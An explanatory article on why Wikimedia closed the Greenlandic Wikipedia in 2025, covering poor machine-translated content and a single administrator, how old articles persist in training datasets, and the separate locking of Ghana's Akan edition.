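On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), cites the lack of a viable community. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator had to find and delete it.

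The committee member also said that people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude towards the project. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site where volunteers develop possible new editions.

Stricter rules alone would probably not have saved the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models, with an exception for machine translation from other editions, but it has many editors to enforce its rules. The Greenlandic edition had one administrator and nobody to take over if that person stopped.

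Closing a Wikipedia edition stops new bad articles from benefiting from Wikipedia's reputation, but it does not remove old ones from training datasets such as FineWeb2, where any collected before the closure remain unless someone deletes them. The closure also deprived Greenlanders of a prominent place to publish corrections for free. Hardly any of them had used it, so the loss was small, but a language with a few active editors would lose more.

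Wikimedia locked Ghana's Akan edition for a different reason. Citi Newsroom reports that volunteers planned to move its articles to separate projects for Twi and Fante, two varieties of Akan, and that speakers of other varieties could propose their own editions. Wikimedia's user group in Ghana was considering a grant for people who helped with the move.
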